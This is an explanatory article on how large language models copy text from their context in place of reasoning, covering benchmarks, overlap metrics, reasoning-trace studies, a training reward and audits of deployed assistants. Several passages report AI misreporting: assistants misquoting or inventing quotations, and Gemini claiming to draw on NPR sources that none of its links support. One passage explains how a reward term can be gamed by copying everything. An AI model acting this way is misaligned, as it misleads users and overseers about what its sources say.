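# Copy-paste shortcuts in large language models: repeating text from the context instead of reasoning

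## What a copy-paste shortcut is

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and running the computation again. The model's context is all the text available to it at each step: the user's instructions, any documents and solved examples, the question, and the model's own output so far. The part that people supply is called the prompt.

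A copy-paste shortcut is text that a model copies from its context because of a surface cue, such as shared words, position or format, when the task requires it to work out the answer. In many other tasks, copying is correct. For example, a model should spell a name from a contract as the contract does, and it should copy the passage when asked for a quotation.

A copy-paste shortcut is one kind of shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where correlations in the data allow a high score on a reading task that was supposed to need a reasoning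 step. In their example, a question about a geology passage asks what helps to determine whether a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. One sentence of the passage repeats nearly all of those words after the phrase "the key bed", so a model can find the answer by matching words, without using any geology.

### A refund policy

Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Returned items receive a full refund within 30 days. Sale items receive store credit." Someone asks what a customer gets for a sale item returned after 10 days. The answer is store credit. To reach it, a reader has to see that the second sentence is an exception to the first, so this customer doesn't get a refund despite meeting the 30-day limit.

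A model that answers "full refund" has probably copied from the sentence that looks most like the question. The refund sentence shares "returned", "item" and "days" with the question and includes a number to compare with the 10, while the sale sentence shares only "sale" and "item". Researchers call these shared words lexical overlap, and in this example the sentence with more overlap leads to the wrong answer.

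However, "store credit" is also a span of the policy, meaning an unbroken run of its words. A model would output it whether it applied the exception or just copied from the sentence containing "sale". A word-for-word match with the source therefore doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

For some tasks the distinction hardly matters. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separate extractive tasks, whose answer stands in the context, from abstractive tasks, whose answer the model has to produce. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the continuation "Cairo" is abstractive, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. The best-known extractive test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built from 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer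 is a span of the passage, so a system that copies nothing cannot score. (Copying comes readily to these models, which contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote the word that followed it.)

*Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite case, where a text contains "a recipe to derive an answer". In its example, a person working for an employer in Canada asks whether to carry on paying UK National Insurance. According to the government's page, people working for an employer outside the European Economic Area carry on paying. No span of the page answers the question. The reader must know that Canada is outside the area and must ask how long the person has been abroad, because the duty covers only the first 52 weeks.

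The refund question falls between the two. It is extractive in form, because both "full refund" and "store credit" appear in the policy, but choosing between them requires the kind of rule-reading that Saeidi and colleagues describe. Copied answers are hardest to interpret on mixed tasks like this.

### The change-the-facts test

One can test for a shortcut by changing the facts so that the right answer changes but the surface cue stays, then checking whether the output changes too. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure for this. Experts make a small edit to an item from an existing test, keeping its accidental features but typically changing its correct label. In one item, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked"; changing only "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events.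 A model counts as consistent only if it answers every version in the set correctly. Across ten datasets, models performed worse on these sets than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases.

The refund question needs two edits because two cues could produce a copied answer. The first edit changes the question to say that the item was *not* on sale, so the customer now gets a full refund even though the word "sale" still appears. The second keeps the original question but swaps the outcomes in the policy, so that returned items receive store credit and sale items receive a full refund.

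| Way of answering | Original | Item not on sale | Outcomes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the policy | store credit | full refund | full refund |
| Copying from the sentence with the most shared words | full refund | full refund | store credit |
| Copying from the sentence that contains "sale" | store credit | store credit | full refund |
| Giving the usual practice of shops, whatever the policy states | store credit | full refund | store credit |

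Three of the four ways of answering give the right answer to the original question. Using both edits distinguishes all four, but either edit alone would fail to rule out one of the wrong ways.

*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) also discusses the need to change the rule itself. Its experiments trained a small decision model on pairs of situations that differed in exactly one condition. Success on such pairs shows that the model is sensitive to the relevant facts, but it could still be using a learned template that gives the same outputs whatever rule the prompt states. The paper describes a stricter control, not yet run, that keeps the facts and candidate answers fixed and changes only the rule, with further baselines in which the rule is missing or shuffled.

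Failing the test is easier to interpret than passing it, but still ambiguous. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) altered single logical operators in reasoning problems so that the answer changed, and counted how often seven open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters still gave the old answer. The rate ranged from about 16% to 42% on FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems, and from about 3% to 24% on a set of ordering puzzles. The authors suspect that the models fall back on answer patterns learned in training, in which case the old answer did not come from the context. Some of the old answers may also be plain errors, since FOLIO has only three labels and a model that picks a wrong label at random will pick the old one half the time.

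Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model's behaviour departs from the task but can't confirm that it matches, because nobody can write every relevant edit. If a model gets all three refund versions right, that result rules out only the three rivals in the table.

### Forms of copying

The oldest form of copy-paste shortcut is choosing a span because it shares words with the question. A very simple program can do this. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested one on their dataset. It kept the candidate answers whose sentences shared the most words and word pairs with the question, then picked among them with a sliding window. The program scored 20%, while people scored 86.8% on the same measure.

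On multiple-choice tests, the prompt includes the answer options, and a model may select one because something in the prompt points to it, or may restate the option as though that were a reason for choosing it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models questions together with a claim that another source had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted a switch to that option only if the same model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Accuracy was much higher when filler replaced the claim of an expert's choice and the wrong option stayed the same, which suggests that the attribution mattered and not just the option's presence. They don't treat all such deference as irrational, and taking an expert's word can be sensible. The change-the-facts test can also be used with multiple-choice questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026)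 includes a version that keeps the listed options and minimally rewrites the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes the correct one.

A model can also copy from an in-context example, which is a solved example placed in the prompt to show it the task. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in which copying from an example and following the stated rule produce different words. One prompt defines four endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three combinations on invented words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", but reusing the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six put at least 70% of the two candidates' combined probability on the copied form, and eight put at most 30% there. Yang and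 colleagues point out that in an ordinary test of learning from examples, copying and following the rule usually produce the same output, so accuracy cannot distinguish them.

A model asked to apply a rule can repeat the rule instead. Asked whether a customer can get any money back for a sale item, it may quote the two sentences of the policy without saying how they apply. Even if it then gives the correct decision, it may not have applied the rule to reach it. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked the written reasoning behind decisions on policies, contracts and regulations. They found that, on average, 40.2% of the correct answers from six models had incomplete grounds. In their opening example, a model is right to reject a claim but gives the wrong reason. It cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused, when the claim should have been rejected because it was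 not covered. The study also counts reasoning as incomplete if every step is sound but a required condition is missing, so the 40.2% figure does not measure how often the models merely repeated the rule.

The copied text can also be a URL. The model reproduces an address correctly from its search results but attaches it to a claim that the page does not support, without checking the claim against the page. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such unsupported claims to be common in answers from AI web search.

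Finally, a model may copy before it answers. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text before the final reply. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed seven of these models copying long stretches of the prompt into the trace. They stress that copying from the prompt "is not inherently harmful". Writing out the two facts a calculation needs is good practice, but copying becomes a shortcut when it replaces the calculation.

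The definition excludes two kinds of repetition. The first is reciting text memorised in training. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, isolates this in a task that names a statutory provision and asks for its wording. The prompt includes no case or documents, so the model cannot copy the wording from the context. The second is looping, where a model keeps repeating its own last phrase or paragraph. Studies that Fang and colleagues review attribute loops to repetitive training data and to uncertainty or overconfidence in the model. A looping model does copy from the context, which includes its earlier output, but the repeated text isn't a substitute for an answer. The definition does include cases where a model reuses a number from an earlier reasoning step when it should have computed a new one.

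### How scoring rules treat pasted text

Whether a shortcut earns marks depends on the scoring rule. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) sets out the two measures that SQuAD uses. Exact match gives a point only if the output is identical to a reference answer. Token F1 treats the output and the reference as unordered bags of words and measures their overlap. It combines precision *P*, the share of the output's words that are in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference's words that are in the output:

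F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A third rule, "contains the answer", gives full marks if the reference appears anywhere in the output.

Suppose the reference answer to the refund question is "store credit" and a model pastes the whole sentence "Sale items receive store credit." Exact match gives 0. For F1, two of the five pasted words are in the reference, so *P* is 0.4, and both reference words are in the output, so *R* is 1. The F1 score is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. Containment gives 1.

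F1 can also reward copying from the wrong place. If the reference were the full sentence about sale items, a model that pasted the full sentence about refunds would score 0.29 for a wrong answer, because both sentences contain "items" and "receive". Containment has a worse flaw, because it gives full marks to a model that pastes the entire policy without selecting an answer. F1 gives that model about 0.25. The model would also get full marks for containment on both edited versions, because the policy contains "full refund" and "store credit" every time. The change-the-facts test detects this model only if the scoring rule penalises the extra words.

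Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the supplied sources support, so measuring it doesn't require a reference answer. In the version that Pham and colleagues use, a separate model estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence, and the score is the fraction of sentences above a threshold. A sentence copied from the passages will almost always pass. In reply to the question about the sale item, "Returned items receive a full refund within 30 days" would score 1, the maximum, because the policy contains that sentence, but the customer would still have the wrong answer. Many builders of document-based assistants nevertheless want high faithfulness, and in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to copy more in order to achieve it.

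## Counting copied text in answers and reasoning traces

To compare how much models copy, researchers usually count how much of each model's output also appears in its prompt. A program can do this for thousands of outputs without access to the model's internals or the correct answers. Three measures are common, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to long passages.

### Overlap rate, copy coverage and copy density

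The overlap rate is the fraction of an output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the prompt. To compute it, a program slides a window of *n* words along the output, one word at a time, and checks whether the same sequence occurs anywhere in the prompt. An output of *m* words has *m* − *n* + 1 windows, so:

overlap rate = matching windows / (*m* − *n* + 1)

Fang and colleagues set *n* to 3 to capture the overall amount of copying and to 10 to pick out long passages. (Such programs usually count tokens, but words are easier to follow in an example.)

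Copy coverage and copy density come from research on news summaries. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised them to describe 1.3 million summaries that 38 publishers had written for their own articles. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each position it finds the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs in the article, records the run as a copied fragment and jumps past it. If the next word doesn't occur in the article at all, the procedure moves on by one word. Long and colleagues apply the same procedure to a model's answer and its context. For an output of *m* words with copied fragments of lengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on:

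copy coverage = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) / *m*

copy density = (*f*₁² + *f*₂² + …) / *m*

Coverage is the fraction of the output's words that lie inside copied fragments. A single shared word counts as a fragment, so an output can score high by using the source's words in a new order. Grusky and colleagues note that such an output may convey ideas the source doesn't contain. Density corrects for this by squaring each fragment's length before summing, so one fragment of ten words adds 100, while ten separate words add only 10 in total.

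Suppose the prompt is "the red box holds nine coins and the blue box holds four" and the output is "the red box holds nine so we need". The output has eight words and six three-word windows. Three of those windows ("the red box", "red box holds" and "box holds nine") occur in the prompt, so the overlap rate is 3/6. The only copied fragment is the first five words, so coverage is 5/8 and density is 25/8. With *n* = 10, the overlap rate is undefined because the output is shorter than one window.

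| Output | 3-word overlap rate | Copy coverage | Copy density |
|---|---|---|---|
| the red box holds nine so we need | 3/6 | 5/8 | 25/8 |
| the blue box holds nine so we need | 3/6 | 5/8 | 17/8 |
| nine coins are inside the red one | 0/5 | 4/7 | 8/7 |

The output in the second row is false, but it has the same overlap rate and coverage as the true one above it because "box holds nine" occurs in the prompt, in the part about the red box. Its density is lower only because the copied words come in two pieces. The third row is a correct paraphrase with an overlap rate of zero. A model that reworded an irrelevant paragraph would also score near zero, even though it had done no more reasoning than one that pasted the paragraph. A quotation that the user asked for counts as copying under all three measures.

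The overlap rate depends heavily on the window length *n*. If a 30-word output contains the whole 12-word prompt once and nothing else from it, the rate is 10/28, or 36%, for three-word windows and 3/21, or 14%, for ten-word windows. Shorter windows also produce more matches by chance.

Research on making models faster provides evidence on chance matches. In speculative decoding, a cheap method guesses the next several tokens and the model checks them all at once. One such method finds where the latest few tokens appeared earlier and guesses that the same text will follow. Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that on reasoning-heavy tasks more than half of these guesses were false alarms, set off by accidental repetitions such as a variable name that recurs in a derivation. They trained a linear classifier to recognise copying from the model's activations.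 On coding problems, Llama-3.1-8B accepted a full 20-token copied guess 30.0% of the time when the classifier signalled copying and 4.7% when it did not.

A short match is therefore weak evidence that a model is in the middle of reproducing a passage. But the classifier isn't fully independent of word counts, because its training labels treated any repeated run of five or more tokens as copying. Eisenstadt and colleagues counted matches with the model's own earlier output as well as with the prompt, so their figure of one half doesn't directly apply to overlap with the prompt alone.

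### Copied text in summaries and answers

Different measures of copying can give very different results for the same text. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) examined short "key facts" drawn from source documents. Only 3.88% of them were verbatim copies of a source sentence, but their overlap with the source, averaged over sequences of one, three and five words, was 0.60.

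*SCURank* (2026) used coverage and density to compare summaries of news articles. Models trained to imitate larger language models' summaries copied more on both measures than the larger models or human writers did. Training on summaries from a more varied set of large models narrowed the gap.

Long and colleagues compared several ways of making Llama-3-8B follow its context when answering questions. With ordinary prompting, the median answer had a coverage of 0.55 and a density of 2.7, so more than half of its words were in copied fragments, but these were mostly short. CoCoLex, a decoding method that makes copying more likely as the model writes, reached a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50. Its median answer was 75 tokens long, and a single unbroken copy of that length would have a density of 75, so these answers were close to pure transcription.

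Long and colleagues suspect "blind copying" here. They point out that on FaithEval, a test whose passages contain deliberately altered facts, CoCoLex produced the reference answer only 17.9% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 34.2% for ordinary prompting. When the model answered directly on the same test, it chose the right option 69.2% of the time with CoCoLex and 67.1% with ordinary prompting, so heavy copying evidently didn't stop it from choosing well in that setting.

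Another method in the comparison, ParamMute, had a median coverage of 1.0, which looks like even more complete copying. Its median answer was four tokens long, because it tended to output the chosen option with no reasoning. Any correct answer to a multiple-choice question would score the same way if the options stand in the context. Coverage is hard to interpret without the length of the output beside it. (The model that Long and colleagues trained to copy more falls between these extremes, and a later section takes up whether its copying makes answers more reliable.)

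### Copying in long reasoning traces

Fang and colleagues made the most detailed count of copying in reasoning traces. They tested seven models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-Plus, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B. The task was GSM-Infinite, in which a program hides an arithmetic word problem inside a long text of other numerical descriptions. A model has to find the relevant facts and chain 10 to 20 operations. Because a program writes the text, the researchers know exactly which parts of each prompt are needed for the solution.

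With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the three-word overlap rate ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The rate rose with prompt length for every model. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, it went from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Some rise is expected even without extra copying, because a longer prompt contains more distinct three-word sequences that a trace can match by accident. Chance can't easily explain the ten-word figures. For Qwen3.5-9B at 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of ten-word windows in the traces occurred word for word in the prompt.

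Fang and colleagues then asked whether traces with more copying were less often right, taking DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens as their main case. They report accuracy separately for problems with different numbers of steps. Adding up those results gives the following totals for 1,050 traces:

| 10-word overlap rate | Traces | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 115 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 462 | 64% |
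| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.6 and above | 16 | 0 | 0% |

Trace length followed the same pattern. It stayed around 21,000 tokens while the overlap rate was below 0.4 and reached more than 58,000 at the highest overlap rates.

Accuracy collapsed once the overlap rate reached 0.4 rather than declining steadily. Below 0.4, the traces that copied more were more accurate. Fang and colleagues describe correct and incorrect traces as clearly separated by their overlap rates, but there was no separation at the low end, where about 20% of each group had a rate below 0.2. Heavy copying was also fairly rare, with 121 traces at 0.4 or above. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from traces below 0.4, so most of this model's errors on the task need another explanation. If the 121 traces with heavy copying had been as accurate as the rest, overall accuracy would have risen from 56% to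 about 62%, which is still a worthwhile gain.

The six other models also lost accuracy at higher overlap rates. Accuracy fell to zero for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B in the highest-overlap groups, where most traces ran out of tokens before they finished. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell as copying increased, but its traces, unlike the other models', did not get longer.

To find out what the models were copying, Fang and colleagues divided each prompt into the evidence that the solution needs and the distractors, meaning everything else. They computed the ten-word overlap rate against each part and took the ratio:

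grounding ratio = overlap with evidence / overlap with distractors

The box example illustrates the calculation with three-word windows. If the question is how many coins the red box holds, the evidence is "the red box holds nine coins" and the distractor is "and the blue box holds four". The false output "the blue box holds nine so we need" has one window from the evidence ("box holds nine") and two from the distractor ("the blue box" and "blue box holds"), so its ratio is 0.5.

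DeepSeek-V3.2's traces had higher ratios when the answer was correct. These traces overlapped more with the evidence and less with the distractors. Ratios were also higher for correct answers in five of the six other models. The exception was again Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little (94% of its traces had an overlap rate below 0.2) that the ratio distinguished correct from incorrect traces less well.

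These results fit Fang and colleagues' view that only indiscriminate copying does harm, but part of the pattern would appear whatever effect copying had. A model that has found the right facts will normally write them down before it calculates, so a high ratio may just mean that the model found them.

A different kind of filler produced very little copying. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed long irrelevant text before competition-style maths problems and inspected the traces of Qwen3-32B. The model briefly mentioned the extra text, labelled it irrelevant and moved on. GSM-Infinite's distractors are probably copied more because they resemble the facts the model needs, so it cannot dismiss them as quickly. If so, the high overlap rates in Fang and colleagues' study reflect the need to search among similar facts, and they shouldn't be read as typical of long prompts.

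### Whether copying causes the errors

Copying could correlate with failure for several reasons. It might use up the token budget and make the useful facts harder to pick out. Hard problems might cause both more copying and more errors. Or a model might copy the prompt because its reasoning has already failed.

To test whether difficulty explains the collapse, Fang and colleagues compared problems with the same number of operations. The collapse appeared at every level. Among ten-step problems, accuracy was 68.8% for overlap rates of 0.2 to 0.4 and 6.2% for rates of 0.4 to 0.6. Among twenty-step problems, it was 53.8% and 16.7%. They concluded that the relationship is "not merely a confound of task complexity".

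The control rules out the number of steps as the main cause. Overall accuracy was 61% on ten-step problems and 47% on twenty-step ones, and that difference is also far too small to account for a fall to 11%. However, the evidence at each level is limited, because every level except ten steps has only 8 to 12 traces with overlap rates between 0.4 and 0.6, and no more than five above that. In six of the seven levels, accuracy also rose from the lowest overlap group to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any increase in copying does harm.

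More importantly, the number of steps is only one of the things that make a problem hard. Two ten-step problems can differ in how closely the distractors resemble the evidence and in how far apart the needed facts are. Either difference could lead a model both to copy more and to fail more. The control also doesn't show which happens first within a trace. Copying for 40,000 tokens may cause a model to fail, or the model may copy for that long because it failed to find a fact.

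Studies of repetition make the second order plausible. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) measured how often four-word sequences recur within a trace and found that repetition rose with the average length of the traces. Manual inspection showed that many of the long, repetitive traces were loops. A loop can also inflate the overlap rate, because the rate counts every window of the output, and a model stuck on one sentence from the prompt adds matching windows each time it repeats the sentence. Running out of tokens can lower measured accuracy, because a trace with no final answer is marked wrong whatever the model had worked out.

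Prompt length is another possible cause of errors, at least in comparisons between short and long prompts. In Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Llama-3.1-8B could recite all the needed evidence without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the padded questions was 24.2% lower than on the short originals. Two smaller open models still lost accuracy when the researchers blocked attention to the padding, leaving only the evidence and the question for the models to process.

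Extra length can therefore lower accuracy even when nothing distracts the model and it finds the facts. This could explain why models in Fang and colleagues' study might do worse at 64,000 tokens than at 8,000 while also copying more. It can't explain the collapse in DeepSeek-V3.2's results, because those prompts were all about the same length.

There is also good evidence that some copying helps. Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of padding in the original prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 35.5% to 66.7%. Much of the benefit presumably comes from discarding the long prompt. The result shows that copying the right text is a practical way to isolate it, but it doesn't show that a copied passage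 helps while the rest of the prompt is still there.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, studied reasoning traces that begin by restating the question. They used a trained detector that also recognises paraphrase, and found restatements at the start of 71% to 86% of GSM8K traces from three open reasoning models. One of the models answered correctly in 63.8% of traces with a restatement and 57.2% of those without, although the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

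Hao and colleagues then took failed traces without a restatement, cut each one off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The insertion raised the share of correct answers from 15.9% to 26.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. It made no difference to Qwen3-8B-Base, a version without reasoning training. Both continuations started from the same half-finished trace, so problem difficulty can't explain the gap. They didn't test an unrelated phrase of similar length, so some of the gain may come from the interruption and not from the restated text.

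They also trained models on two nearly identical sets of worked solutions, one with an opening restatement and one without. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K after training with restatements and 90.8% without. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did slightly worse with restatements (78.2%) than without (80.5%) under strict scoring.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that pasting the prompt twice made little difference when models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties across the tests. According to the paper, this is because the reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt anyway.

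These findings don't contradict Fang and colleagues, because a short restatement of a school problem is very different from 30,000 tokens of transcribed filler. But they do show that an overlap rate has no fixed meaning. To settle the causal question for long prompts, an experiment could sample many traces for the same problem, stop them at the same point, and then either allow or block further copying of distractors, which none of these studies did.

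### A reward for copying the right text

The nearest substitute is a training experiment by Fang and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts at each problem and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Ordinarily the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their reward, called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), adds two terms based on three-word overlap rates:

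reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with evidence − 0.3 × overlap with distractors

In the box example, suppose a trace consists of "the red box holds nine so we need" and ends in the right answer. Half of its windows come from the evidence and none from the distractor, so it scores 1 + 0.05, or 1.05. A trace with "the blue box holds nine so we need" and a wrong answer scores 0 + 0.017 − 0.1, or about −0.08. A correct trace always gets at least 0.7 and an incorrect one at most 0.1, so copying the right text can't make up for a wrong answer. The overlap terms mostly serve to rank attempts that are equally right or equally wrong. Sequences that occur in both parts of the prompt don't add to the penalty.

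Computing the reward requires knowing which parts of a prompt are evidence. For 2,000 of the 3,200 training problems, the programs that generated the text supplied this information. For the other 1,200, the researchers picked one to three chunks of an ordinary web document and had a language model write a question that those chunks answer. They kept the question only if a second attempt to answer it, using just those chunks, gave the same answer. The training prompts were 16,000 to 32,000 tokens long.

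Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models and tested them on five long-context benchmarks that played no part in the training. The average scores on the full sets, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, were:

| Model | Before training | Accuracy reward only | Accuracy and evidence terms | All three terms (GEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
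| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |

Training with GEAR beat training for accuracy alone by 2.1 to 4.6 points here, and by 1.5 to 2.8 points on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 11 of the smallest model's 15.6-point improvement at the longer length. GEAR also reduced copying on Ruler, a synthetic retrieval benchmark. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had an overlap rate of 27.0% with GEAR, compared with 35.7% after training for accuracy alone, and its traces were 2,066 tokens long instead of 2,808.

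Adding only the evidence term made every model worse than training for accuracy alone did. On Ruler, it roughly doubled trace length, to 5,727 tokens, and left the overlap rate almost unchanged at 36.6%. Fang and colleagues explain that a model can raise its overlap with the evidence by copying everything. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because it divides by the length of the trace, and a model that copied a whole prompt would fill most of its trace with distractors. Repeating the evidence would score better and also lengthen the trace. Under either explanation, the term rewards quotation whether or not the model uses what it quotes.

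The penalty alone also failed. With only the accuracy and distractor terms, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 72.0 on the shorter prompts, against 78.5 for accuracy alone and 81.3 for the full reward. The authors explain that a model penalised in this way, with no incentive to quote evidence, copies less of everything, including what it needs. If copying distractors were the whole problem, penalising it should have helped by itself. GEAR's gains may come largely from teaching models to recognise evidence, with less copying as a side effect.

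The gains also depend on the weights. The same model scored 78.4 with both weights at 0.1 and 78.6 with both at 0.3, no better than with the accuracy reward. Raising the penalty to 0.5 while keeping the evidence weight at 0.1 lowered the score by less than a point. The researchers compared these settings on the benchmarks they used for the main results, so the chosen setting may look slightly better than it would on new tests.

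In one of their examples, the model must find the three most frequent words in a long list of invented words. Before training, Qwen3.5 copied the list into its trace until it ran out of tokens at 16,384, with an overlap rate of 97.6% and no answer. The model trained with GEAR answered correctly in 2,920 tokens, with an overlap rate of 0.6%. The model trained for accuracy alone had an overlap rate of 0% but also failed. After a sensible start, it repeated the word "hldjac" until it ran out of tokens.

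## Quotations, URLs and rule texts in deployed assistants

In most of the studies above, researchers wrote the prompts and so knew exactly what a model could copy. People who audit a commercial assistant see the question, the answer and the cited pages, but not the rest of the context, such as the company's instructions or search results that the answer did not cite. They can check whether a quotation is accurate or whether a page supports a claim, but they can usually only infer where the model got its words.

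How much a model should copy also depends on the kind of text. Quotations and URLs have to match the original exactly. The exact wording of a law or company policy matters too, but the user usually wants to know how the rule applies to a particular case.

### Copying from cited pages

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four products that search the web and write an answer with citations. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each. Paid annotators judged whether the citations supported each sentence and rated how helpful the answer was on a five-point scale. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

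For each citation that gave at least some support, the annotators also picked out the supporting sentences on the cited page. Liu and colleagues compared these with the engine's sentence using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Engine | Similarity to source (BLEU) | Citation precision | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.0% | 4.48 |
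| Perplexity | 22.3 | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources and had the most precise citations, but the lowest rating for usefulness. Across the four engines, citation precision correlated at −0.96 with usefulness and 0.80 with BLEU, a measure of text overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both results, because a page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may not answer the question.

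In one example, someone asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. It copied statements about biological evolution from its sources and cited them correctly. This looks like a copy-paste shortcut based on the shared word "evolution". But ordinary search results for the query were also about biology, so the model may have had nothing better to copy.

The correlations are weak evidence for the general claim, since each is calculated from four averages. Without Bing Chat, the correlation between copying and precision turns negative, because Perplexity had the least copying and the highest precision of the remaining three. The BLEU scores also leave out every citation that gave no support. The later audits described below check whether sources support answers but don't measure how closely the answers copy them, so they can't show whether the same trade-off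 exists in current products.

### Direct quotations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, checked quotations on a much larger scale. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

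Some of the quotations were close paraphrases inside quotation marks. A BBC article quoted a union leader on "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity changed these phrases to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation" but kept the speaker and the figure of £8,000. In another answer, Perplexity kept the start of a European Parliament statement about Türkiye but changed the end, so that the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet" instead of being "not up for negotiation". ChatGPT quoted "balanced and fair" correctly but attributed it to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of his economy minister. Other quotations had no counterpart in the cited source.

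Most of these errors are the opposite of a copy-paste shortcut, because the task called for copying and the model wrote something else. They are also fairly easy to catch, because a program can search the cited page for the quoted words, as long as the quotation and the page are in the same language. This search would miss the Zelensky error, since the quoted words are on the page.

It is hard to say whether assistants have become better at quoting. In an earlier BBC study, reported by Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The later figure of 12% is not directly comparable, because it counts answers instead of quotations and covers many more languages.

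The EBU and BBC also compared BBC results from the two rounds, which were six months apart. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The first round used some paid versions and the second used only free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

Newer models still misquote text at least occasionally. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Five of the problems they noted, all in reviews by GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0, were classed as misquotations or invented quotations. One expert commented that the model had misquoted the paper's author and then criticised the author for the misquoted claim.

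The news study may also contain a true copy-paste shortcut. Each question began with an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The journalists found statements about sources that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. One Gemini answer described its main points as "drawing from NPR sources", but none of its 11 links led to NPR.

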